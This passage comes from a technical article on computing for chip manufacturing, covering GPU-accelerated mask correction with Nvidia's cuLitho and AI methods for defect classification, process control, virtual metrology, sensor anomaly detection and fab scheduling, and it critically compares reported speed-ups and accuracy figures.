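O is the light field as it leaves the mask. Each Φₖ is a pattern of blur that the scanner's light source and optics produce, and wₖ is its weight. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces every point of the field with a blurred spot and adds up the spots.

The program then blurs the image a second time, because the chemicals in the resist spread before they settle. It places the printed edge wherever the brightness equals a threshold that engineers have fitted to measurements. The distance from this edge to the intended one is the edge placement error, e. To correct it, the program also needs the ratio m between the movement of the printed edge and the movement of the mask edge that causes it. It moves the segment by:

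Δs = −e / m

If a line prints 4 nanometres too short and m is 2, the program extends the mask shape by 2 nanometres, measured at the scale of the wafer. This also changes the light that reaches neighbouring edges, so the program has to simulate the new mask and correct it again. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran 16 rounds of conventional correction for comparison. In each round, the program accepts only moves that follow the mask maker's rules, such as the minimum width of a shape and the minimum gap between shapes.

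The loop searches for the mask M that minimises the difference between the printed pattern Z and the target Z*:

E(M) = Σ_F ∫ [Z(r; M, F) − Z*(r)]² dr

Z and Z* are 1 where the pattern should be and 0 elsewhere, and the sum covers one or more focus settings F. Focus matters because wafers are not perfectly flat, so some areas always lie slightly above or below the sharpest image. A mask that prints perfectly at best focus may produce broken lines 45 nanometres away from it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the error at three focus settings. If the error at best focus is too large, the program corrects that error first. Otherwise, it corrects the average of the three errors.

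### Inverse lithography

OPC can only shift pieces of the layout's outline, while inverse lithography solves for the whole mask. The program typically divides the mask into pixels, calculates how a small change in each would affect E, and adjusts all of them together, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. The resulting outlines are smooth curves. The program may also add separate shapes, called assist features, that are too narrow to print but sharpen the image of the shapes beside them.

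This freedom requires far more computing. The largest area that a standard scanner can expose at once is 858 square millimetres, or 858 trillion pixels at one per square nanometre. Practical programs use coarser pixels, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues still estimate that inverse lithography typically takes ten times as much computing as OPC. According to Siemens, chipmakers have used it in memory chips and to repair problem spots in other layouts, but its run time and inconsistent results made it impractical for full chips. The results are inconsistent because many different masks can print nearly the same pattern, so two identical circuits may get different mask shapes and behave slightly differently.

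### What cuLitho moves to GPUs

The cuLitho library supplies the basic operations for both methods, and programs such as Synopsys's Proteus call them. Distant shapes have almost no effect on each other's image, so software can cut a full chip into small tiles and correct each with only a margin of its surroundings. There may be millions of tiles, according to Synopsys's *Accelerating Computational Lithography and Chip Design with NVIDIA*. Chipmakers have long spread these tiles over thousands of CPUs. A GPU can also divide the work within each tile.

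The simulation of light suits GPUs best. A Fourier transform turns each convolution into a multiplication at every frequency, and none of these multiplications has to wait for another. But moving only the simulation to GPUs has a limited effect. If it accounts for a share p of the original run time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by:

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Simulation often takes about half the run time, so moving only that step to a GPU could at most roughly double the overall speed. For the whole program to run 34 times faster, no more than 3 per cent of the original run time can remain on the CPU. Nvidia therefore had to move the geometry as well, which is harder because neighbouring edges may be far apart in memory and different shapes need different sequences of instructions. A GPU works best when thousands of calculations follow the same sequence on adjacent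 data.

The table shows the speed-ups that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report for these geometric operations.

| Operation | Purpose | How the GPU divides the work | Speed-up over CPU software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining shapes | Merge, subtract or resize shapes before correction | Many pairs of edges at once | 34 |
| Finding neighbours | List the edges close to a given edge | One search per edge | 165 |
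| Enforcing mask rules | Limit moves that would break a rule | All segments at once | 33 |
| Tracing and measuring printed edges | Find where the brightness crosses the threshold, and the resulting error | Each cell of the image separately | 176 |

cuLitho sorts the edges by position and encloses nearby ones in nested boxes. If a search area doesn't touch a box, the program can skip everything inside it. This avoids comparing every edge with every other, which would be impractical because a million edges form 500 billion pairs.

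To enforce the rules in parallel, the GPU program's calculations have to exchange intermediate results. Suppose two edges are 24 nanometres apart, the smallest permitted gap is 20, and each edge needs to move 3 nanometres towards the other. Either move alone is allowed, but together they leave a gap of 18. A CPU program handles the edges in turn, so it moves the first by 3 nanometres and the second by only 1, giving a symmetrical pattern a lopsided correction. By exchanging results, the GPU program can consider both edges at once and move each by 2.

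The data also have to stay on the GPU. The H200 GPU used in these tests reads its own memory at 4.3 terabytes per second, while a standard connection to the CPU carries 128 gigabytes per second, about 34 times less. Even a few transfers in each round could cancel much of the gain.

### A first guess from generative AI

The loop needs fewer rounds if it starts from a nearly correct mask. In March 2024 Nvidia said that generative AI could supply such a mask and double the speed of cuLitho. Conventional physical methods would then produce the final version.

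Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe a later version in which a neural network predicts the finished mask from three images: the target pattern, the brightness that an uncorrected mask would produce, and a map of how that brightness responds to changes in the mask. Engineers train it on masks that have been through all 16 rounds. Training penalises differences between the predicted and finished masks, and between what the predicted mask would print and what the scanner can achieve. A second network learns to distinguish predicted masks from real ones, and the first is also penalised when the second succeeds. The program then converts the prediction into movements of the original segments, so the edges stay straight and existing software can continue from there.

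This halved the number of rounds and made the whole calculation 1.7 times faster. The speedup was less than twofold, presumably because the prediction takes time and some steps lie outside the loop. The figure excludes training time, which engineers can spread over all the chips that use the same optical model and type of layout.

The physical simulation checks and corrects the network's prediction as part of preparing the mask, whereas engineers must separately check the output of a surrogate for etching. A bad guess therefore mainly adds rounds of correction. In the tests, masks that started from the network's guess printed as accurately as the others and broke none of the mask maker's rules.

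### The test on wafers at imec

The tests covered 25 layouts of the lowest wiring layers for imec's 3-nanometre process, with 1.6 billion shapes on 22 square millimetres. For correction at best focus only, cuLitho was on average 34 times faster than the CPU software without AI and 57 times faster with it. With all three focus settings, the speed-ups fell to 14 and 24, still relative to a CPU calculation at best focus. Correcting for focus thus took about 2.4 times as much computing, which the researchers considered too much for CPUs.

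They then printed wafers with both kinds of mask and took 7,350 electron-microscope images. The patterns were about equally good in focus. At 45 nanometres out of focus, isolated lines from the CPU masks became too thin or broke, while those from the cuLitho masks stayed intact. With the cuLitho masks, the range of focus in which the patterns printed acceptably grew from 59 to 80 nanometres, and the average error in line width across that range fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres.

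This is good evidence for correcting at several focus settings. A CPU running the same correction should produce much the same mask, but the GPUs made the computation practical. A wider focus range should also improve yield, but the researchers did not measure it.

### Speed-ups from 2023 to 2026

At cuLitho's launch in March 2023, Nvidia claimed a speed-up of more than 40 times; Singh gave the exact figure as 42. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia calculated that 500 of its systems, with 4,000 H100 GPUs in total, could do the work of 40,000 CPU systems using 5 megawatts instead of 35. A mask that took two weeks would be ready overnight. Later that year, chief executive Jensen Huang put the speed-up at 50 times, according to *Chip Manufacturing ‘Ideal Application’ for AI, NVIDIA CEO Says* (Caulfield, 2023).

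In March 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC and Synopsys were putting cuLitho into production. Joint tests had shown speed-ups of nearly 60 times for masks with straight edges and 45 times for curved ones. DatacenterDynamics noted that the number of GPU systems needed to replace 40,000 CPU systems had fallen from 500 to 350. The GPUs were still H100s, so the improvement probably came from the software.

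Later figures are mostly lower. In May 2025 Costa put cuLitho's speed-up on the newer Blackwell GPUs at up to 25 times. He also reported that Synopsys's lithography simulator S-Litho had run 20 times faster on a Blackwell GPU than on comparable CPUs, and that Synopsys projected the same gain for Proteus. That October, Nvidia (2025) announced a 20-fold gain at Samsung, which was building cuLitho into its own OPC software. The announcement gives no baseline, and its summary applies the same figure to transistor simulation.

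In the 2026 conference talk *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI*, Synopsys executive Buehler-Garcia also reported a 20-fold speed-up, with jobs that had taken weeks finishing in two days. Siemens's Calibre program runs up to 12 times faster with cuLitho, according to 이. ASML, which builds the scanners, announced in 2023 that it would add GPU support to its own lithography software.

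| Date | Work | Speed-up over CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | cuLitho at its launch | 42 |
| March 2024 | cuLitho with TSMC and Synopsys, straight-edged masks | Nearly 60 |
| March 2024 | cuLitho with TSMC and Synopsys, curved masks | 45 |
| May 2025 | cuLitho on Blackwell GPUs | Up to 25 |
| October 2025 | Samsung's OPC software with cuLitho | 20 |
| February 2026 | Nvidia and imec, best focus only | 34, or 57 with AI |
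| 2026 | Synopsys's OPC and inverse lithography on H200 GPUs | 20 |
| October 2026 | Siemens's Calibre with cuLitho | Up to 12 |

The figures come from different programs, and each depends on how many CPU cores count as one unit, so the decline doesn't mean that GPUs have become slower. Buehler-Garcia equates one H200 system with 20 CPU systems and says it uses half as much power. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that 353 H200 systems could replace 40,690 CPU servers, or about 115 servers each, and cut power use by a factor of 13. They describe this as a 12-fold reduction in servers, but that figure fits only the number of racks. The two GPU systems may differ in size, but this can't account for the difference in power savings. Nvidia's CPU baseline uses AMD's Milan processors, which date from 2021, while Buehler-Garcia doesn't name the CPUs.

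### How 40 times faster can mean 33 per cent more work per dollar

In June 2026 Nvidia described TSMC's results differently, saying that cuLitho improved "cost effectiveness or cycle time" by 20 to 50 per cent over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. Cycle time here means how long the computation takes, not a wafer's time in the fab. Cost of ownership normally includes electricity, space and maintenance as well as the purchase price. For the same total spending, TSMC can compute 20 to 50 per cent more masks or finish the same masks sooner. A ten-day computation would take 6.7 to 8.3 days if the percentages refer to speed, or five to eight days if they refer to time saved.

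One possible explanation for the gap between this and a speed-up of tens of times is the price of the hardware:

gain in work per dollar = speed-up / ratio of hourly costs

If GPU hardware is 40 times faster than the CPU hardware it replaces but costs 30 times as much per hour, it does 40/30, or 1.33, times as much work per dollar. That 33 per cent gain matters more than the 40-fold speedup to a company that already spreads its tiles over thousands of servers. Such a company could also have finished sooner by buying more CPUs, so its constraint is budget rather than the speed of one machine.

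Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that the 57-fold speed-up reduces the cost of computing each layer by a factor of only 5.7, which implies that the GPU hardware costs ten times as much per hour as the CPU hardware in the comparison. At that ratio, the 34-fold speed-up without AI would give 3.4 times as much work per dollar, and the 14-fold speed-up with correction at three focus settings would give 1.4 times as much. The latter gain, 40 per cent, is within TSMC's range, but that may be a coincidence, since neither company says whether TSMC corrects its masks in this way.

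The result also depends on the CPU used for comparison. If a newer server does twice as much work per dollar as the Milan machines, the 3.4 becomes 1.7. TSMC may also have moved only part of its work to GPUs, or its cost of ownership may include software licences and staff, which faster hardware doesn't make cheaper. Nvidia's announcement describes the baseline only as "CPU-based computational lithography". It doesn't specify the processors, the type of mask or the share of the work that runs on GPUs, and neither does an Nvidia blog post from the same month that repeats the result.

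TSMC's figure is probably the better guide to what a large chipmaker saves, because it includes the cost of the hardware. However, Buehler-Garcia shows data from the research firm TechInsights indicating that GPUs' price premium over CPUs is shrinking. In the example above, a fall in the cost ratio from 30 to 20 would raise the gain from 33 to 100 per cent. GPUs are also worth more to a fab that cannot get more electricity or data-centre space, whatever its budget.

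### Curved masks for full chips

Chipmakers can also use the extra speed to make better masks. Nvidia wrote in 2024 that inverse lithography had been in the scientific literature for two decades but was too slow for accurate use on full chips. If it takes ten times as much computing as OPC and cuLitho makes it 45 times faster, a full chip would take less than a quarter of the time that ordinary OPC takes on CPUs. At the hourly cost ratio of ten derived above, it would still cost about 2.2 times as much. A fab would therefore choose it for more accurate printing, perhaps only on the most difficult layers.

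The demand comes partly from the newest EUV scanners, called High-NA, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55. They print finer lines but have a shallower range of focus, so the mask has to tolerate focus errors better. Curved inverse lithography has been described as essential for these machines. The wafers at imec don't show how much curves would add, because they were all printed with straight-edged masks on an older type of scanner.

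Siemens also uses machine learning to make inverse lithography faster. It trains one model to predict the main shapes and another to predict the assist features, using masks that its inverse lithography program computed for a set of training patterns. As with Nvidia's network, the prediction is only a starting point for further optimisation. Synopsys uses AI to tune the settings of the correction program, which engineers otherwise adjust by trial and error. Buehler-Garcia reports a sevenfold gain in productivity for that task but does not describe the comparison.

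Curves make the later steps harder. Software can approximate a curve with many short straight lines, but the files become very large. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from Intel that each of its masks already holds the equivalent of five petabytes, and expects High-NA and inverse lithography to increase mask data processing tenfold. A newer file format stores the outlines as Bézier curves, each of which needs only four points, P₀ to P₃:

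B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

As t goes from 0 to 1, B(t) traces the curve from P₀ to P₃, while P₁ and P₂ determine how it bends. The format saves space but makes the mask rules harder to check. A short formula gives the distance between two straight edges, but the closest points of two curves can lie anywhere along them, so the program has to search for them. Siemens calls this check a bottleneck for curved masks and has written a version that runs on GPUs. SemiWiki's *GPU-native mask rule checking eliminates the curvilinear mask rule check bottleneck* (2026) covered it in June.

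The mask maker also needs a machine that can write curves. Older electron-beam writers build up a pattern from rectangles and simple triangles, one after another, so a smooth edge requires many exposures. Multi-beam writers sweep hundreds of thousands of tiny beams across the mask and switch each one on and off, so their writing time hardly depends on the shapes. Caulfield names IMS Nanofabrication and NuFlare as makers of mask writers. Both use GPUs to convert the pattern into exposures and to correct for distortions in the writing process. The American company D2S builds computers for this purpose. A mask maker with only older writers may have to simplify the curves and lose some of their benefit.

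After a mask is written, an inspection machine compares it with a reference image. KLA and the Japanese company Lasertec use GPUs to calculate this image with a combination of optical physics and neural networks, and to find the differences. For a curved mask, the calculation has to predict the rounding and blurring along every bend. If the prediction is slightly off, the machine reports harmless differences as defects. Engineers who respond by making the machine less sensitive may miss real defects, which the scanner would then print in the same place on every wafer.

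## Finding defects and keeping the process steady

A mask defect appears in the same place on every wafer, but many other faults vary from one wafer to the next. A particle lands on the surface, a hole fails to open or a cleaning step leaves residue. The machines also change as deposits build up on chamber walls and parts wear out, and a chamber behaves differently after a technician has cleaned it. A shift too small to matter in one step can push a later one out of tolerance. The fab has to find defects a few nanometres wide and correct its recipes before drift spoils wafers. The AI models for these tasks learn mostly from production data rather than a solver's results.

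### Producing the images

An optical inspection machine scans the wafer with light and compares each chip with its neighbours, which should look the same. It records any difference in brightness above a set level as a possible defect. A defect much smaller than the wavelength can still scatter enough light to show up, but the image is too blurred to reveal what it is. The machine also picks up harmless differences, such as slight variations in the thickness of a film.

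An electron beam gives a much sharper picture, but it is slow because the machine moves the beam across a small area and counts the electrons that come back from each point. A 30-centimetre wafer has about 2.8 quadrillion pixels if each is 5 nanometres wide, so a machine that records 100 million a second would need nearly eleven months to scan it. Fabs therefore usually scan large areas optically and use the electron beam for suspicious spots and small samples of critical patterns.

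Another way to save time is to stop measuring once the answer is clear. In *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis*, Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose where on the wafer to measure next. After each measurement, the program estimates how uncertain its classification of the wafer's defects still is. It uses conformal prediction, which keeps enough possible answers to include the right one, say, 95 per cent of the time. Examples with known answers are used to work out how many that is. The method cut measuring time by about 40 per cent, with 98.4 per cent accuracy, so one machine could handle up to 1.7 times as many wafers.

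### Sorting defects from harmless marks

Fabs produce millions of high-resolution inspection images a day, according to Nvidia's *Optimizing Semiconductor Defect Classification with Generative AI and Vision Foundation Models*, far more than engineers can look at. A vision model sorts them into types of defect and can have a separate class for harmless marks. Many recent models are vision transformers, which cut the image into small patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly update each list with information from the others. The result is a list z that describes the whole image. A final layer then calculates a score for each class c:

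p(c) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

The weights w and b come from training, and the scores add up to 1.

*Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) tested a transformer called DINOv2 on more than 7,400 electron-microscope images from IBM's fab in Albany, New York. The images show 11 types of defect from two stages of the process. As far as the researchers know, DINOv2 had not been trained on any semiconductor images. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers first used it unchanged, classifying each new image by the labelled images with the most similar lists. This method needed 50 labelled images per type at one stage and 100 at the other to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. When they trained the model further on the labelled images, 5 and 15 per type were enough.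 Having the model label more images, and training it on those as well, raised accuracy by another 2 to 6 per cent.

Images from the same wafer can look alike for reasons unrelated to the defect, so the researchers never split them between the training and test sets. Results varied by defect type. Of the images that the final model assigned to one type, 18 per cent belonged to others, and it failed to recognise 16 per cent of the images of a second type. Every image showed a defect, so the test doesn't measure how well the model rejects harmless marks.

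### Setting the threshold

To separate real defects from harmless marks, engineers choose a threshold and review every mark that scores above it. Suppose an optical scan finds 10,000 marks, of which 100 are real defects. The results at three thresholds might be:

| Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
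| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

The share of defects found is called recall, and the share of alarms that are real is called precision. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Accuracy, the share of all marks that the model classifies correctly, is of little use here, because a model that labelled every mark harmless would be 99 per cent accurate but find no defects.

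The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a model's score p is a reliable probability, a false alarm costs F and a missed defect costs M, reviewing a mark pays off when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a defect costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, engineers should review every mark with a score above 1 per cent. They may not have enough staff or electron microscopes to do so. In that case, a model that better separates defects from harmless marks would help more than a different threshold.

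### Metropolis and TAO Toolkit at TSMC

TSMC classifies defects with Metropolis, Nvidia's platform for vision AI, and TAO Toolkit, its software for adapting pretrained models. The older method uses convolutional neural networks, which look for patterns by applying small filters to an image. Nvidia says these networks often need thousands of labelled images for each type of defect. A new product changes the background pattern in the images, a new inspection machine changes their brightness and sharpness, and a new process brings unfamiliar defects. Engineers then have to label more images and retrain the network.

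Nvidia's alternative starts with NV-DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on millions of unlabelled images. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The program cuts several pieces from an image and gives them to the two copies, which turn each piece into a set of numbers that add up to 1. It then adjusts the student to bring its numbers S closer to the teacher's numbers T for a different piece of the same image, by minimising:

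L = −Σₖ Tₖ log Sₖ

The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The two copies see different pieces, so matching individual pixels doesn't help, and the network learns features the pieces share.

Engineers then repeat this training on unlabelled images from their own fab. In the last stage, they keep the network fixed and train only a simple final layer, like the one in the formula for p(c), on a few hundred labelled images. When the process changes, they may need to retrain only that layer.

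Nvidia's worked example uses circuit boards, not wafers. Adapting the model with about a million unlabelled images raised its accuracy from 93.84 to 98.51 per cent, which cut the number of mistakes from roughly 25 to six on a test set of about 400 images. In a similar experiment by Nvidia, 100,000 unlabelled images were enough to beat the general model. The first example still used about 600 labelled images for training, in addition to the test images, although Nvidia describes the method as "eliminating the need for labeling and frequent retraining".

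The closest figures for chips come from an unnamed manufacturer that Nvidia describes as leading. Training a model on the manufacturer's unlabelled images improved accuracy by up to 8.9 per cent compared with a model without that training, and productivity by up to 9.9 per cent. Nvidia doesn't give the starting accuracy or explain how the manufacturer measured productivity.

Nvidia reports that its tools help TSMC detect nanometre-scale defects better and reduce repeated labelling and retraining. In a blog post from the same month, Nvidia adds that the tools improve the inspection of rare defects. Neither source gives a figure for accuracy or yield. The circuit-board example makes the claim about labelling plausible, but yield would improve only if engineers also found and removed the cause of the defects.

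### Patterns across a whole wafer

The position of defects can point to their cause. A wafer map shows which chips on a wafer failed, and the failures may form a ring, a scratch or a cluster near the edge. Nvidia trained Cosmos Reason, a model that handles both images and text, to classify these maps and reports an accuracy of over 96 per cent. The training data came from WM-811K, a public collection of 811,457 maps from a real production line. *SemiFA* (2026) notes that a group of convolutional networks, with their predictions combined by vote, had already reached 96 per cent on a reduced version of the same collection. The two tests may have used different maps, but the results give no reason to think that Cosmos Reason classifies much better.

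Engineers can ask the model questions about an image. In Nvidia's example, the output identifies a ring in the centre of the wafer and lists chemical contamination as the likely cause. Several faults can produce a similar ring, so engineers still have to check the machines' records before acting on such an answer. Nvidia also uses these models to label images for other classifiers, which it says can halve the time needed to build one.

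### Defects with few examples

Pretraining reduces the number of examples a model needs, but engineers also need examples to test it. If a model recognises all 15 available images of a rare defect, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could show that the rate is below 1 per cent only if the model recognised about 300 images without a mistake. A fab that had collected 300 examples of a serious defect would already have lost many chips.

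One solution is to train a model only on images of intact patterns and have it flag anything unusual. The model needs no examples of defects, but it also flags unfamiliar marks that are harmless, and it can't identify the type of defect.

Manufacturers can also generate artificial images of defects, as two Taiwanese electronics makers do with Nvidia's software. At Pegatron, the software cut deployment time for AI inspection by 67 per cent. Inventec generated more than 10,000 images of flaws in notebook casings, and its internal tests suggest that this reduced data collection and manual labelling by about 30 per cent and improved anomaly detection by about 10 per cent. A scratch on a casing is easier to imitate than a defect in a transistor, whose appearance depends on the materials and how the electron beam interacts with them. Artificial images also cover only the defects that somebody thought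 to generate.

### Correcting the next wafer

A defect image shows that something has gone wrong. Process control tries to prevent it, by measuring wafers that are still good and adjusting the recipe as the machine drifts. Suppose an etch removes r nanometres per second and the chamber adds an unknown offset b. After an etching time t, wafer k has a trench of depth:

yₖ = r tₖ + bₖ

The standard method, run-to-run control, keeps an estimate b̂ of the offset. After each measurement it updates the estimate, then calculates the next etching time for the target depth T:

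b̂ₖ₊₁ = w(yₖ − r tₖ) + (1 − w) b̂ₖ

tₖ₊₁ = (T − b̂ₖ₊₁) / r

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest measurement counts. For example, if the target is 100 nanometres, the rate is 2 nanometres per second, the starting offset estimate is 0 and the weight is 0.5, the first etch lasts 50 seconds. If the trench then measures 104 nanometres, 4 more than the target, the estimated offset becomes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 nanometres, so the next etch lasts (100 − 2) / 2 = 49 seconds.

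If the chamber really has an offset of 4 nanometres, a weight of 0.5 makes the second trench 102 nanometres deep, the third 101 and the fourth 100.5. A weight of 1 would remove the whole error by the second trench. But if the reading of 104 was only a measurement error and the true offset is 0, a weight of 1 makes the next trench 4 nanometres too shallow, compared with 2 nanometres at a weight of 0.5.

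A low weight suppresses such noise but responds slowly to real drift. If the offset grows by d nanometres per wafer, the depth error settles at d/w. At 0.1 nanometres per wafer, the error is 0.2 nanometres with a weight of 0.5 and 1 nanometre with a weight of 0.1. If 25 more wafers go through the chamber before each measurement arrives, the trenches are another 2.5 nanometres too deep. In this example, the delay matters far more than the choice of weight, and faster computers shorten it only if they can replace some of the measurements.

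### Choosing among hundreds of thousands of parameters

The rule above corrects one setting using one measurement, but the cause of the variation may be in a different step. TSMC uses Nvidia's cuML, a library that runs common machine-learning methods on GPUs, to narrow hundreds of thousands of process parameters down to the inputs its models need. Nvidia says this has significantly reduced process variation, but it gives no figure and doesn't name the methods TSMC uses.

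A simple method is to rank the parameters by their correlation with the quantity of interest. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, a study from Samsung and two South Korean universities, do this with the standard formula:

ρ = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here zᵢ is a sensor feature for wafer i, yᵢ is the measured result, and a bar marks an average over all the training wafers. Each feature gets a value from −1 to 1, and the program keeps the features whose values are furthest from zero. A GPU helps most when engineers look for combinations of parameters, since 200,000 of them form about 20 billion pairs.

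With so many parameters, some will correlate with the result by chance. If none of the 200,000 had any effect, about 10,000 would still pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. With 500 wafers, the strongest chance correlation would be around 0.2. Engineers can require much stronger evidence, or check whether a correlation also appears in other wafers.

A persistent correlation can still be misleading. In the production data that Choi and colleagues examined, some sensor readings rose gradually over time, and so did the typical value of the quantity being predicted. Any two things that rise over the same months are correlated, even if neither affects the other. A gas-flow reading might track etch depth only because both change as the chamber ages. The reading could then help predict the depth, but adjusting the gas flow might do nothing or make matters worse.

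To find the cause, engineers have to change one setting at a time, usually on test wafers. Simulation can help them decide what to try. *Powering Efficiency*, Semiconductor Engineering's report on the October 2025 SEMICON West fair, describes Lam Research's virtual version of a process, which includes every deposition, etch, clean and measurement. Lam says engineers can use it to work on several causes of failure at once.

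### Predicting measurements that the fab did not take

Measuring a wafer takes time, so fabs measure only a sample. Virtual metrology estimates the measurements for the other wafers from data the machines already record. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) lists film thickness, etch depth and the size of critical features among the quantities such models predict. An estimate is available soon after the wafer leaves the chamber, so the run-to-run rule could use it in place of y without waiting for a measurement.

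Choi and colleagues predict these values from two kinds of data. Sensors record conditions such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, and a spectrometer records the light that the plasma emits, which depends on the substances in it. The program summarises each signal with simple features such as its average, its steepest rise and its strongest frequencies. It selects the most relevant ones as described above and trains a model on them. That model then stays fixed, and two small programs correct its prediction as new measurements arrive:

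ŷ = main prediction + correction for changed signals + correction for the environment

The first correction adjusts the influence of features whose behaviour has shifted. The second adjusts the prediction based on recent errors under the same conditions. If a chamber's latest wafers all came out about 1.5 nanometres thicker than predicted, the second correction would raise the next prediction for that chamber. Engineers can see how much each part contributed, which helps them judge whether the prediction makes sense.

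The researchers tested the method on two sets of real production data, always predicting later wafers from earlier ones. On the final, unseen wafers, it was on average 6.1 per cent better than the strongest competing method for one set and 10.1 per cent better for the other. However, the program received the true value for each wafer immediately after predicting it. A fab that measures only one wafer in 25 would supply a twenty-fifth as many corrections, and supply them later, so the advantage could be smaller in practice.

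Models also transfer poorly between machines. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) notes that engineers often train a separate model for each chamber or product, which limits its use elsewhere. Maintenance can have a similar effect on a single machine, because a new part or a recalibrated sensor suddenly changes the readings. Engineers therefore need real measurements after maintenance, when predictions are least reliable and they most want to know whether the chamber is working properly.

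Most models also predict a single number per wafer, such as the average etching rate, which doesn't show whether the etch is uniform. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) explains that predicting many points across the wafer remains difficult, partly because there are few measurements to learn from.

A controller that relies on wrong predictions can make the process less accurate. In the etching example, if the model predicts 104 nanometres when the true depth is 100, the next trench will be 2 nanometres too shallow, and the error will grow if the model keeps making the same mistake. Engineers can limit the error by giving predicted values less weight than measured ones.

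### Looking for faults in sensor data

Some faults are too sudden or unusual for gradual correction. A gas valve may stick, or a sensor may freeze at a normal-looking value and hide what is happening in the chamber. Fabs traditionally set fixed limits for each signal, but these must be adjusted constantly as machines drift, and the limits miss faults that show up only in a combination of signals.

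Nvidia's NV-Tesseract is a family of models for data recorded over time. NV-Tesseract-AD, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, learns what normal signals look like by removing noise from them. During training, the program corrupts sensor data with noise, lightly at first and then more heavily, and the model learns to restore them. In use, the program compares the real signal x at time t with the model's reconstruction x′:

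r(t) = ‖x(t) − x′(t)‖

A large difference between the data and the model's reconstruction suggests a fault, because the model has learned to reconstruct mainly normal behaviour. The first version handled only one signal at a time and failed or produced trivial results on noisy public data. The second version can combine many signals.

Engineers must again choose a threshold, this time for r. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) describes two kinds of threshold, developed for Nvidia, that adapt to drift. The segmented version divides the data into periods of similar behaviour and gives each its own limits. The multi-scale version calculates limits over short, medium and long windows and combines them, giving the short window more weight when the signal is changing rapidly. Li and Gautam compared both with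 a fixed threshold set at the 99th percentile of the training data. Their wafer-manufacturing test used 1,763 data points, 143 of them faulty.

| Threshold and confidence setting | Faults found, out of 143 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| Multi-scale, 99% | 30 | 81 | 27% |
| Segmented, 99% | 30 | 104 | 22% |
| Multi-scale, 95% | 40 | 149 | 21% |
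| Segmented, 95% | 43 | 183 | 19% |

The adaptive thresholds find five to seven times as many faults, but even the most sensitive one misses 100 of the 143, and four in five of its alarms are false. Part of the gain probably comes from raising more alarms, since a lower fixed threshold would also have found more faults. The confidence settings are also misleading. One might expect a 95 per cent setting to raise false alarms for about 5 per cent of the normal data, but the segmented version raised them for 11 per cent.

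These results are too weak to be used to stop a machine automatically, but they could help engineers choose which wafers to measure. The labels record whether each item passed or failed the fab's tests. Some failures may not show up in the sensor data, which would limit any method.

For fabs, Nvidia emphasises that NV-Tesseract can identify when a fault began. Suppose a chamber processes a wafer every four minutes and engineers discover a problem 100 wafers after the last good measurement. If the model correctly dates the fault to 40 minutes ago, they need to examine about ten wafers instead of 100. If its estimate is too late, faulty wafers continue to the next step. Nvidia gives no figures for how accurately the model dates faults. The company intends the model to supplement a fab's existing alarms. In 2025, Nvidia still listed training on a fab's own data as a future feature.

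Nvidia released the second version of NV-Tesseract-AD openly in June 2026. The model has 2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Nvidia's *NV-Tesseract-AD 2.0 Overview* (2026) lists the wafer data among the model's test sets but gives no scores, and it restricts the model to research and development.

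## Scheduling and modelling the factory

When a machine fails, the wafers waiting for it are delayed or have to go to another machine, which disrupts later steps. Wafers move through the fab in carriers called lots, which usually hold 25, so a fab with 120,000 wafers in process has at least 4,800 lots to direct.

### Why fabs are hard to schedule

Unlike a car on an assembly line, a lot returns to the same groups of machines for layer after layer, so new lots compete with others that are almost finished. SMT2020, a public computer model of a fab for testing scheduling methods, has more than 1,000 machines in about 105 groups, and some of its products go through more than 600 steps. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the German chipmaker Infineon, compares SMT2020 with data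 from a real fab that has about as many machines but more than ten times as many products.

Some steps have time limits between them, because a wafer's surface may corrode if it waits too long, and the fab may then have to repeat the earlier step. Many machines need a new setup when they switch from one process to another. Some process several lots at once, so the fab must decide whether to start one half-empty or wait for more lots. Not every machine in a group can do every step, and machines break down without warning. Urgent lots, known as hot lots, go ahead of the rest.

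A schedule assigns each step a machine and a start time, S. If lots i and j need the same machine, p is the processing time and s is the time needed to change the setup between them, the schedule has to meet one of two conditions:

Sⱼ ≥ Sᵢ + pᵢ + sᵢⱼ  or  Sᵢ ≥ Sⱼ + pⱼ + sⱼᵢ

A time limit of L between one step and the next adds another:

S_next − (S + p) ≤ L

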